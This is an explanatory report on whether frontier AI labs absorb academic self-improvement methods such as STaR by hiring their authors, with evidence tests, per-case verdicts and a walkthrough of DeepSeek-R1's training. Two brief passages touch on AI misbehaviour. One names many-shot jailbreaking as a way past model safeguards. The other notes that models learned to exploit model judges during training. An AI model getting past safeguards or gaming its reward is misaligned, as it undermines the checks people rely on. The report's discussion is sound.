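Internships give a lab some of this knowledge before the student graduates. Several of the researchers who developed hyperagents, for instance, were interns at Meta. The student contributes ideas and labour, and the company contributes models and computing power. When the internship ends, the code and the records of failed runs usually stay with the company. The student returns to university with know-how, but may have agreed not to share it.

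In a joint appointment, a professor works for a university and a company at the same time, so know-how can flow both ways. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research group FAIR used to let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time. Some professors told the magazine that these arrangements are as common as ever, while others said that competition for talent has made them rarer. Using US job records, Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of academic AI researchers held more than one job in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% in 2001–2016. But the records miss most consulting work and stop before the release of ChatGPT, so they can't settle whether joint appointments have become rarer.

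A professor on academic leave works at the lab full-time and can later return to the university with whatever isn't confidential, but many don't return. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues who have joined AI labs on leave to stay there, according to *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张's Chinese summary of a July 2026 report by The Information. Gonzalez said he would find it very hard to give up a lab's resources and go back to working with poorly equipped graduate students. In Akcigit and colleagues' data, about 70% of the AI researchers who left academia were still in industry five years later.

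Buying a start-up can bring in a whole team along with its code. In 2013 Google bought a start-up that had grown out of Geoffrey Hinton's lab at the University of Toronto, and Hinton moved to Google with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Google thereby hired everyone who had developed AlexNet, a neural network that had won an image recognition contest the year before and did much to start the current era of AI. Sanders and Schneier also describe "reverse-acquihires", in which a technology firm hires a start-up's most important staff without buying the company. The firm gains their know-how but may not get the code.

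Frontier labs also hire self-improvement researchers from start-ups. On 27 July 2026, Lilian Weng announced she was leaving Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded. Two days later, news broke that she would lead research on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), another Chinese technology article.

### How much researchers publish after they move

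If hiring takes research out of public view, researchers who move to companies should publish less afterwards. Earlier attempts to measure this mostly tracked people through the affiliations on their papers, so the researchers of most interest, those who stopped publishing, dropped out of the data.

Akcigit and colleagues avoided the problem by linking a large database of publications to US Census records of people's employers and pay. This gave them the job histories of 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021, whether or not those researchers were still writing papers. They compared academics who moved permanently to industry with academics who moved to another university, matching them by age, field and year. Comparing movers with other movers matters because any change of job can disrupt a person's research. The moves took place between 2004 and 2018, and Akcigit and colleagues counted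 papers and patents for three years before and after each one.

Before the move, the two groups' output followed similar trends. Three years after it, those in industry were writing about 65% fewer papers a year, relative to the comparison group, and producing more than six times as many patents. The patent increase was from a small base, as the chance of producing any patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points. The chance of publishing at least one paper fell by 30 points, or about a third, so most of the movers were still publishing something.

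This doesn't mean that companies kept 65% of the movers' research secret. Some of these people will have gone into engineering or management and done less research of any kind, and outsiders can't tell whether a company blocked a paper or nobody wrote one. Selection may also play a role, since people who are tired of writing papers have more reason to leave academia. Comparing the movers with other job-changers doesn't remove that effect.

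### Whether a publication leads to a job

In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied an earlier step, asking whether publishing a paper makes a top technology firm more likely to hire its author. A simple correlation between publishing and hiring can't show this, because someone who already wants to work at Google may choose the conferences where Google recruits, and talented researchers tend to get both more papers accepted and more job offers.

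They got around this with data from ICLR, which has published its submissions, including rejected papers, with their referee scores and decisions since 2017. Referees score each paper from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning a marginal rejection and 6 a marginal acceptance. ICLR took most papers that averaged above 6.5 and rejected most that averaged below 5. Between those averages, the outcome could depend on which editor handled the paper. Chance plays a large part in such decisions. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, a second review rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted.

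The sample consisted of about 18,000 authors who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. The basic calculation is a difference in differences:

effect = (A_after − A_before) − (R_after − R_before)

A is the share of accepted authors who work at a top firm, and R is the same share for rejected authors. Subtracting the change among rejected authors removes anything that affected both groups, such as a hiring boom. This works only if the two shares would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which was doubtful here because accepted authors already had better papers and different careers.

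Miserocchi and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled accepted ones. They estimated the probability p that ICLR would accept someone with a given set of scores and job history, then counted each rejected author with that record p/(1 − p) times. An author with an 80% chance of acceptance counted four times, and one with a 10% chance counted as one ninth of an author. In their preferred version, they chose the weights so that the rejected and accepted groups had the same averages for features such as typical referee score, education and previous employment.

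Among authors who weren't already at a top firm, having a paper accepted raised the chance of working at one by about 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. The study's overall estimate across methods is 2 to 6 points within one to three years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points after three years, compared with about 2 points for more established academics. Even the unweighted estimate, 2.4 points, was equal to 54% of the rate at which rejected authors moved to top firms.

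This comes closer to a causal result than the comparison of job-changers because an editor decided who got the ICLR publication, and luck played a part. The researchers Akcigit and colleagues studied chose to go into industry, and their reasons for going may also have been reasons to publish less. The ICLR comparison still isn't an experiment. Even after weighting, the accepted papers had average scores 0.38 points higher, and something missing from the data, such as a well-connected supervisor, could explain part of the effect.

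The ICLR result is also weak evidence that firms hire authors to get their methods. The rejected papers are public too, and the weighting makes them similar in quality to the accepted ones, so a firm that wanted only the methods would have good reason to recruit from both groups. Acceptance mainly adds a credential and a chance to meet recruiters. Those meetings seem to matter somewhat, because among students and postdocs, acceptance raised the chance of joining one of the conference's smaller sponsors within a year by about 1 percentage point, with no increase for companies that sponsored ICLR only in the year before or after. Firms may notice a method only after a conference accepts the paper, but the pattern fits hiring for ability at least as well as hiring for methods.

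Miserocchi and colleagues estimated the loss to public research using a separate comparison that doesn't rely on ICLR's decisions. They followed researchers who moved to top firms and researchers who moved to tenure-track university posts, from five years before the move to five years after. By the end, publications among those at top firms had fallen by about 57% relative to the university group, and AI publications by about 46%. They roughly calculate a loss of 1,050 AI papers a year, plus 1,978 in other areas of computer science.

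These totals could be too high or too low. Some researchers may publish more than usual just before a move to attract an offer, which would exaggerate the later fall. Others may have been on a steep upward path that would have continued at a university, in which case the loss is larger than estimated. The choice of comparison group also matters, because new tenure-track professors are under heavy pressure to publish. Researchers who moved to top firms became more likely to write AI papers in the top tenth by citations, so quality did not fall across the board. The decline in publishing was smallest in natural language processing, the research area closest to language models.

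Neither study covers today's frontier labs well. Akcigit and colleagues' comparison includes job changes only up to 2018. Miserocchi and colleagues have data up to 2023, but their publication comparison also stops with moves made in 2018 because they needed five years of records after each move. Google had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, only a year earlier, and big companies were still fairly open about such work. The "top firms" in the study are Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. Labs have become more secretive since then, so people who join them now probably publish even less, but these studies can't show by how much.

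Both teams also tracked people, and a researcher's move to a lab is weak evidence that their method moved too. A researcher whose output falls by 65% may have built a published method into a lab's pipeline or spent three years on something unrelated. Neither dataset would show a method that a lab adopted without hiring its authors.

### The moves of 2026

Only rough counts and individual cases are available for recent years. The best older count comes from Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who found that 211 AI professors left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups, as the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* recounts. By July 2026, at least 80 current or former professors worked at just four leading AI companies, according to a rough count by The Atlantic that 爱范儿 cites. The first figure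 covers departures over fifteen years and the second covers people employed at one time, so the two can't be compared to get a rate of increase.

Labs also hire physicists, philosophers and economists, so many of the professors on such lists don't work on training methods. Chad Jones, a Stanford economist, joined Anthropic while on leave to study AI and economic growth, as 新智元 reports. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) discusses his absence this year and that of another professor at Stanford's business school. Jones's move is unlikely to bring a self-improvement method into Anthropic's pipeline.

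The computer scientists on The Information's list are more relevant. According to 张's summary, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign both joined Meta in July 2026. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on leave in March. Jain had earlier researched reinforcement learning for small open models, which a lab might want to try at a larger scale. The move alone doesn't show whether Google DeepMind uses any of that research.

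New PhDs get less press attention but probably carry more methods, because there are far more of them and they have usually done the hands-on work. According to Stanford's AI Index, which 爱范儿 also cites, 40.9% of new AI PhDs went into industry and 41.6% into academia in 2011. By 2022 the shares were 70.7% and 20%. Zucker's *AI Talent Frenzy Complicates How Universities Retain, Recruit Doctoral Students*, in The Information, reports that universities also find it harder to recruit and keep doctoral students. When a student leaves early, unfinished work may go straight into a company without ever becoming a paper that outsiders could find.

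### Who receives the knowledge

Hiring spreads knowledge as well as removing it from view. A method that a few people at one university understood can reach hundreds of engineers, and then many users through a better model. Researchers also take their experience with them when they move between labs, as Jan Leike did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. The rise in patenting among researchers who move to industry also makes some knowledge public, because patents, unlike trade secrets, are published.

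When a method spreads through hiring, most of the people who learn how it works are employees of a few companies. Users get the better model without finding out how the lab trained it. Moves between labs help competitors that can afford to hire, and Axios describes companies paying repeatedly to recruit or retain "the same small circle of people". A patent makes an invention public but allows its owner to stop others from using it. A lab can also patent one component of its pipeline and keep the rest secret.

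When AI labs hire professors away, students lose access to what those professors know. Miserocchi and colleagues cite Gofman and Jin, who found that students start fewer companies after technology firms hire away their AI professors. Gonzalez describes an ideal cycle in which academics learn from industry and return to teach what they learned, but he doubts the cycle will continue if so few return. Jennifer Chayes, dean of Berkeley's computing college, argues that losing researchers to closed labs will also make it harder for the West to compete with Chinese open models.

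Hiring can also leave outside assessors with fewer independent experts to consult. A method's developers are among the people most likely to recognise it in a lab's results, but once the lab hires them, they work for the company being assessed. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns more broadly of society losing the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

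## Traced cases and the strength of the evidence

A researcher's new job is easy to find, so accounts of absorption tend to start there. Five tests help to show whether the method entered the lab's training too:

1. An author of the method moved to the lab.
2. The timing fits, meaning that the author arrived or the paper came out early enough to affect the model in question.
3. The mechanism matches. What outsiders know about the lab's training resembles the method, ideally in details that other methods don't share.
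4. Someone with knowledge of the training says that the lab used the method.
5. Independent invention is unlikely, because the lab had neither similar work of its own nor another source for the idea.

A method can pass several tests and still be less likely than not to have entered a lab's pipeline. As a made-up example, suppose a lab absorbs one in ten published methods, which gives any one method odds of 1 to 9. If absorbed methods are twice as likely as the rest to have an author at the lab, finding an author there raises the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. If good timing and a similar mechanism each double the odds again, they reach 8 to 9, or 47%. Even that is too high, because an author's move often guarantees good timing, and the two shouldn't then count separately. A clear statement from the people who trained the model would be stronger evidence than all three tests together.

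A verdict of "documented" requires such a statement, from the developers or from others with direct knowledge. "Probable" means the claim is more likely true than false. "Unproven" covers every weaker case, including some claims that may well be true.

### The idea before STaR

Independent invention is hard to rule out for STaR because its central loop is older than the paper. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced expert iteration and applied it to the board game Hex. A slow search program, the "expert", looks ahead to find good moves, and a neural network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate them. The improved network then guides the next search. Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration for STaR, which replaces the expert with a check against the answer key.

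That paper came from University College London, so this rival origin is partly academic. But when OpenAI researchers took up expert iteration, they credited a different 2017 work, by a DeepMind team that trained programs to play board games against themselves. The two groups had arrived at much the same loop that year. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) traces the underlying mathematics back further, to a 1997 paper by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton.

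OpenAI was also applying the idea to language models before STaR appeared. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) trained a model to write proofs in Metamath, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Based on their results, they saw continued training on the proofs the system found as a strategy for "continuous self improvement".

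*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) did this in Lean, another formal language. In each round, the model searched for proofs, a program kept the successful searches, and the researchers fine-tuned the same starting model on everything collected so far. After eight rounds, the model proved 62.6% of held-out theorems in a single attempt, up from 56.3%. The procedure needed no human-written proofs of the practice problems. STaR uses the same basic procedure, including restarting from a fixed model each round.

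Zelikman and colleagues cite this work and note that it required problems translated into Lean, a program that could judge each proof directly, and a model trained to estimate which lines of attack were promising. STaR needed none of these. It worked on questions in ordinary language and checked only the final answer. This was an advance, but for OpenAI it would have been a fairly short step from its own published work. Academic researchers had also drawn on OpenAI's work, since Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from OpenAI.

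### STaR and Grok 3

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a STaR author from its first year. Yuhuai (Tony) Wu, who shared first authorship with Eric Zelikman, came from Google as one of the twelve co-founders, as The Decoder (2026) reports. He led the reasoning team and left in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Zelikman joined in March 2024, on leave from his doctorate at Stanford, and stayed until September 2025, when he co-founded the start-up Humans&.

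On his website, Zelikman takes credit for "kicking off and scaling reinforcement learning for reasoning" for the reasoning version of Grok 3. He also lists work on the pretraining data for Grok 2 and the reinforcement learning recipe for Grok 4's agents. xAI announced Grok 3 eleven months after he joined, so the case easily passes the authorship and timing tests.

Later in the same paragraph, Zelikman mentions that he wrote STaR at Stanford, but he doesn't connect it to his work at xAI. A summary of his interview on the No Priors podcast, No Priors' *Humans&* (2025), likewise covers STaR and his interest in scaling reinforcement learning without tying the algorithm to a Grok model. The omission is hard to interpret, because a founder looking for staff and investors would benefit from saying that his method had trained a famous model, but Zelikman may have promised xAI to keep its training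 private.

xAI's own description is too general to help much. According to xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the company trained its reasoning models with reinforcement learning on an unprecedented scale, and they learned to backtrack and correct their errors. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the problems were mainly mathematics and code, and that xAI had not disclosed its training methods. This fits STaR, and it fits almost any other way of rewarding a model for correct answers.

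The resemblance goes deep enough that even a more detailed description might not settle the matter. Suppose a model attempts a problem ten times and succeeds three times. A STaR-style filter gives each correct trace a weight of 1 and each wrong one a weight of 0. Many reinforcement learning methods first subtract the average score, here 0.3. Correct traces then count for 0.7 and wrong ones for −0.3, so training also pushes the model away from its mistakes. The two procedures look different. But if r is the score of a trace, p its probability and b any fixed number to subtract, then

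E[(r − b) · ∇ log p] = E[r · ∇ log p] − b · E[∇ log p] = E[r · ∇ log p]

The middle term is zero because E[∇ log p] is the sum of p · ∇ log p over all possible traces, which equals the sum of ∇p. Probabilities sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0. On fresh samples, both procedures therefore move the weights in the same direction on average, and the subtraction mostly reduces noise. An outsider who learned that xAI rewards correct answers couldn't tell whether its engineers had started from STaR or from a textbook.

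More specific details would be stronger evidence. If xAI disclosed that Grok 3's training used hints like STaR's, the match would be hard to attribute to chance. Without such a detail, the case passes the mechanism test only weakly.

xAI also had other places to get the idea. Igor Babuschkin, another co-founder, had been a co-author of OpenAI's 2022 paper on expert iteration. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, five months before Grok 3, which told every competitor that the approach worked. The Chinese lab DeepSeek published a recipe for its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, though that was probably too late to shape much of Grok 3. Nor was Zelikman the only person designing the training. Keiran Paster, another early xAI employee, writes on his own site that he did the "training and data recipes" for the same reasoning models.

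It is still hard to believe that two STaR authors, one of them leading the reasoning team, worked on this problem without using what they had learned from STaR. xAI probably benefited from their know-how, but it is unproven that it trained Grok 3 with a procedure someone could recognise from the STaR paper. The second claim is the relevant one for whether labs absorb academic methods, and Zelikman's account does little to establish it.

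### STaR and OpenAI's o1

The link to o1 is better known but weaker. In July 2024, Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* described a secret project that one source said had similarities to STaR. Two months later OpenAI released o1, which Metz (2024) identified as the model that staff had called Strawberry.

The source may have meant that OpenAI built Strawberry from STaR, but could just as easily have been explaining a secret method by comparing it to a similar public one. Reuters also heard that OpenAI kept Strawberry's workings a close secret even from its own staff, so any one source may not have known much about them. The internal document that Reuters saw described the project's goals but not its methods. A company spokesperson didn't directly answer questions about Strawberry.

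The article also quotes STaR's senior author, the Stanford professor Noah Goodman, whose comments can be mistaken for confirmation of the link. He was talking about STaR when he said the method could in theory take language models beyond human-level intelligence, a prospect he found "both exciting and terrifying". He had no affiliation with OpenAI and wasn't familiar with Strawberry.

The authorship evidence is also weak in this case. Zelikman and Wu were working for xAI, a competitor, when OpenAI released o1. Jesse Mu, the remaining author, is now at Anthropic. OpenAI could have adopted the method without hiring any of them, since the paper was public, but then the claim rests almost entirely on the resemblance between the method and o1.

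Three of o1's developers described their work in an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Brown had studied poker and was impressed by how much game-playing programs improved when they had more computing time before a move. He wanted to apply this to language models, and he said that much of the years of research at OpenAI failed. Lightman had spent most of two and a half years there trying to make models better at mathematics, using several purpose-built systems. He grew more confident when one training run produced better results than all of these systems and the model began to identify its own mistakes and backtrack.

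One would expect this kind of history if OpenAI had developed o1 largely from its own work. It isn't proof, because the interviewers acknowledged at the start that the guests could say only so much about how the model works. Akkaya said that OpenAI trained the o1 models with reinforcement learning "to be able to think". OpenAI was no more specific when it announced o3, a later model in the series, referring to "large-scale reinforcement learning". People who build on a decade of shared ideas may also forget, or never have known, which paper suggested which step.

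Outsiders had already matched the same project to other methods. In November 2023, when the press knew it as Q-star, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert hypothesized in his newsletter that it combined tree-of-thoughts reasoning, process reward models and synthetic data. Tree-of-thoughts has a model explore several lines of reasoning and compare them, and a process reward model scores each step of an answer instead of only the result. Neither is part of STaR. So little was known about the project that an informed reader could make a plausible case for several published methods.

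OpenAI staff very likely read the STaR paper, and it may have encouraged them to move from formal proofs to ordinary language. But the company had proposed in 2020 to train a model on its own verified output, and had done so by early 2022. The claim that OpenAI took the method from STaR is unproven, and independent development explains the known facts at least as well.

### A lab that tested part of STaR and dropped it

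The clearest record of a frontier lab working with STaR comes from Google DeepMind. Singh and colleagues describe ReST-EM, a method in which a model generates many solutions, a program keeps the correct ones, and the researchers fine-tune the original model on them before the next round. They applied it to Google's PaLM 2 models, using problems in competition mathematics and programming.

Singh and colleagues list STaR among the methods closest to their own, ReST-EM, and explain how the two differ. STaR takes the model's single most likely solution to each problem, while ReST-EM samples many. STaR also uses hints. Singh and colleagues tried hints in preliminary experiments but left them out of ReST-EM after finding a large increase in solutions that reached the correct answer through incorrect reasoning.

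This is unusually good evidence, and it complicates the idea of absorption. Singh and colleagues knew the STaR paper, tested its most distinctive component and rejected it. ReST-EM and STaR still share the loop of generating, filtering and retraining, but expert iteration uses that loop too. The researchers present their method as a modification of ReST, an earlier Google DeepMind method, so even here STaR wasn't the direct source.

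Google did have personal links to STaR. Wu was at Google Research when he worked on it, and Zelikman spent the summer of 2022 there as a student researcher. Neither co-wrote *Beyond Human Data*. Someone who knew only about those two jobs and the similarity between the methods might have concluded that Google absorbed STaR through its staff. The published comparison is more accurate, but Google DeepMind could have kept it private.

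The paper documents experiments on PaLM 2, but it doesn't establish what Google uses in its products. A method that works in research may never reach the pipeline for a released model.

### The authors of STOP, SEAL, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the AI Scientist

Two of STOP's authors, Zelikman and Adam Kalai, are known to have joined frontier labs. Kalai worked on STOP at Microsoft Research and later joined OpenAI, where he has published on why language models state falsehoods with confidence, a topic far from programs that rewrite their own scaffolds. On his site, Zelikman describes working on training data and reinforcement learning at xAI, neither of which resembles STOP. He also says he led several experimental projects that xAI has yet to release, which may or may not involve self-rewriting code. The only evidence connecting STOP to either lab is that one of its authors moved there.

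The Darwin Gödel Machine's first author, Jenny Zhang, also led the later work on hyperagents, largely at Meta. Her team published that work in detail, so outsiders know how Meta's researchers built on the original method. The hyperagents paper is not evidence that anyone at Meta uses hyperagents to develop commercial models.

SEAL would be difficult to trace even if all its authors joined frontier labs, because a lab has good reason to keep only the half that needs less compute, in which a model rewrites documents before training on them. Developers were already doing this before SEAL appeared in 2025, so a lab could confirm the practice without revealing whether it had used SEAL. Hiring a SEAL author would be some evidence of the lab's interest in models that keep learning, but very little evidence of what is in its training pipeline.

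Sakana AI and academic partners released the AI Scientist in 2024. The system proposes a machine learning experiment, writes the code, runs it and drafts a paper on the results. It belongs to automated AI R&D more than to self-improving training. Labs now have agents that propose and test ideas in some projects, which broadly resembles the AI Scientist. But automating every step of a research project is an obvious goal for a company with a capable model, and labs would almost certainly have pursued it without Sakana's paper. A shared design choice, such as the same way of reviewing drafts or choosing among ideas, would be stronger evidence of influence.

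None of the four methods has been shown to be part of a frontier lab's pipeline. For the scaffold methods, where the authors went to work is also a poor guide to whether a lab uses the method, because a lab could run the published code in an afternoon without hiring anyone.

### Muon as a comparison

Muon, an optimizer from outside self-improvement, shows what good evidence of adoption looks like. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's weights. Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced Muon in late 2024, in a blog post and public code instead of a conventional paper, and Jordan then joined OpenAI.

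Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix, whereas most optimizers treat the weights as a long list of separate numbers. It keeps a running average of recent gradients, M, which can be decomposed as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of the update in each direction. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which sets all the strengths to about 1. If M would change the weights by 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon makes the two changes roughly equal. Computing the decomposition exactly would be slow, so the code approximates UVᵀ by applying a short polynomial several times, with coefficients that Jordan tuned by experiment, the first of which is 3.4445.

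The Chinese lab Moonshot AI then published *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), which credits Jordan, gives the same coefficients and describes two changes Muon needed in larger models. Later that year, Moonshot's report on Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters and downloadable weights, described a further variant that keeps training stable. Outsiders know that Moonshot adopted Muon because its developers named the method. Even if they hadn't, coefficients such as 3.4445 would be strong evidence, because two teams are very unlikely to choose the same unusual number independently.

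Moonshot used Muon without hiring Jordan. OpenAI did hire him, but that doesn't establish that it trains its models with Muon. It may well do so, since the method is easy to try and he would know how to fix problems with it. But OpenAI may already have had a better optimizer, or assigned him to other work. Tracing adoption through researchers' careers would therefore suggest that OpenAI uses Muon, which is uncertain, and miss Moonshot's documented use.

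Muon's example only partly applies to self-improvement methods. An optimizer is a compact piece of mathematics that a developer can name in one sentence of a technical report. A self-improvement method involves the choice of problems, the verifier, the filter and the training schedule. After a few months of changes, the engineers may disagree about what to call it, so a lab could fail to mention STaR without hiding anything.

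### Methods that left no trace, and the choice of cases

*Quiet-STaR*, a well-known method from the same lead author, is a useful control. Zelikman published it in 2024, the year he joined xAI, so authorship and timing link it to xAI as strongly as they link STaR. But nothing in xAI's description of Grok 3 suggests that xAI used it. Grok 3 reasons for seconds or minutes before it answers, while Quiet-STaR inserts a short thought after every token of ordinary text. The extra computation would be a good reason for a lab not to use it.

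Someone determined to link Quiet-STaR to Grok 2 could still point out that Quiet-STaR learns from general web text and that Zelikman worked on Grok 2's pretraining data. This argument is weak, but it has the same structure as the argument that STaR went into Grok 3. In both, the author moved and then worked on something related. The STaR version is more persuasive mainly because reinforcement learning for reasoning turned out to be very successful.

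Mu's career also bears on whether a STaR author's presence at a lab is good evidence that the lab uses STaR. If it were, the inference would apply to Anthropic as well as to xAI, since Mu moved to Anthropic, which also trains models that reason before they answer. Yet the work listed on his site includes a paper on a different subject, many-shot jailbreaking, which is a way of getting past a model's safeguards by filling its prompt with examples.

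Famous cases are misleading because people find them by working backwards. They start with a successful model, look for an earlier paper that resembles it, and then check whether an author works at the lab. Suppose there are 1,000 papers on self-improvement. One in five has an author who later joins a frontier lab, and one in ten describes a method that labs end up using anyway. If the two are unrelated, 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 20 papers will have both. Each would look like the source of a lab's method, even if no lab had taken anything from any of them.

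The number of similar methods makes a coincidence even more likely. Besides STaR, Singh and colleagues discuss at least seven other relatives of ReST-EM, with uses ranging from robot control to machine translation. If these eight methods had five authors each, and every author had a 5% chance of working at a given lab, the chance that at least one of the 40 worked there would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Researchers' careers aren't independent, so the real figure would differ. But a lab that trains a model on the model's own correct answers probably employs someone who published a version of that idea.

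The same habit can also hide cases where labs did absorb a method. No one will search for the origin of a method that quietly saves a lab 5% of its computing costs, or of one from an obscure paper whose authors stayed at their university. Famous successes are therefore weak evidence of how often labs absorb methods, and could lead to an estimate that is too high or too low. A fairer study would choose papers before their outcomes were known, such as every self-improvement paper from one year of a conference, then follow all the authors and look for signs of use at every lab. Most of the entries would probably resemble the one for Quiet-STaR.

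### Verdicts

| Claim | Best evidence for it | Main weakness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI used know-how from STaR's authors in Grok 3 | Wu led the reasoning team, and Zelikman started and scaled reinforcement learning for reasoning | Neither has said which lessons carried over | Probable |
| xAI trained Grok 3 with STaR itself | The same, plus a broad similarity | xAI named no method and had other sources for the idea | Unproven |
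| OpenAI built o1 from STaR | One anonymous source told Reuters of similarities | OpenAI had done similar work before STaR | Unproven |
| Google DeepMind tested STaR's hints | Singh and colleagues report the trial | They dropped the hints, and the trial was research | Documented, as a trial only |
| xAI absorbed Quiet-STaR | Its lead author joined in 2024 | Grok 3's known behaviour doesn't resemble it | Unproven |
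| xAI or OpenAI absorbed STOP | Zelikman and Kalai moved there | Their known work there is on other subjects | Unproven |
| A frontier lab absorbed SEAL | Labs have reason to use its cheaper half | That half is older than SEAL | Unproven |
| Meta researchers built on the Darwin Gödel Machine | The published work on hyperagents | No evidence of use in Meta's commercial models | Documented, in research only |
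| A frontier lab absorbed the AI Scientist | Labs' research agents resemble it in outline | The goal is obvious without the paper | Unproven |
| Moonshot AI absorbed Muon | Moonshot's own reports name and describe it | None of importance | Documented |
| OpenAI absorbed Muon | Jordan works there | His job doesn't reveal which optimizer OpenAI uses | Unproven |

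## What changes when a lab scales a method up

A method may behave very differently inside a lab than it did in the paper. A university group might train a model with 7 billion parameters for three days on eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. A lab that adopts the method will probably apply it to a stronger model, with many more problems and for far longer, in a pipeline that already contains many other techniques. Each of these changes can make the method work better, work worse or fail.

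Labs rarely publish enough for outsiders to follow what changes when a method is scaled up. One exception is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which DeepSeek explains how it trained its reasoning model R1 using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, about 110 times as many as GPT-J, the model used in the STaR experiments. Its researchers first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. A program rewarded answers that matched the answer key or passed software tests, and gave a separate reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags. The researchers didn't use another model to judge answers to the reasoning problems, because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges in large-scale training.

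The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which one of DeepSeek's own researchers had proposed. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, 16 in this case. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, the answer's "advantage" is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

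To save time, the program generated 8,192 answers at once and trained on them in 16 batches, so the model had already changed by the time it reached the later batches. GRPO corrects for this with a ratio, ρᵢ, which is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The training program maximises the average, over all questions, of

(1/G) Σᵢ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · KL

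The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to push any one answer's probability much further in a single round. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty. PPO, an older algorithm, usually needs a second model of similar size to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory.

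Unlike STaR's filter, GRPO pushes the model away from wrong answers. It also gives more weight to rare successes. If only 1 of 16 answers is correct, that answer's advantage is 3.87, whereas STaR would weight it the same as any other correct answer. R1-Zero used no worked examples or hints, and its researchers updated one model for 10,400 steps instead of restarting from the original each round.

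R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest for US high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make the main model, R1, DeepSeek went back to the pretrained model and trained it in four stages:

1. The researchers fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. They ran reinforcement learning with GRPO, adding a reward for staying in one language.
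3. They sampled several answers to each problem from the resulting model and kept the correct, readable ones. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model again on about 600,000 of these and 200,000 other examples.
4. They ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which added rewards from models that judge helpfulness and harmlessness.

The third stage of R1's training is close to one round of STaR without the hints, and like STaR it restarts from the pretrained model. DeepSeek calls this stage rejection sampling and mentions STaR in its survey of related work. If the company had said only that it trained R1 with reinforcement learning, outsiders wouldn't have known about this stage.

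R1 reached 79.8% on AIME, about level with OpenAI's o1 at the time. The training stages affected different skills differently. After the first stage, the AIME score was only 59.0%, well below R1-Zero's. The first round of reinforcement learning raised it to 74.0%, and the later stages raised it to its final level. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and R1 scored 87.6%.

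### From a few GPUs to a lab's pipeline

The base model can determine whether a method works at all, as it did for STaR and STOP. DeepSeek's early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful gains on AIME, and the models started repeating themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve.

Factors other than size also matter. In another DeepSeek experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME after about 10,000 steps, compared with 7.9% for its developer's standard instruction-tuned version. A method can also be less useful on a stronger base model that already does most of what the method would teach it. A lab may not need to run the method on its small models, because fine-tuning them on a larger model's answers can work better. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% after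 its own reinforcement learning, while one of the same size scored 72.6% after fine-tuning on R1's answers.

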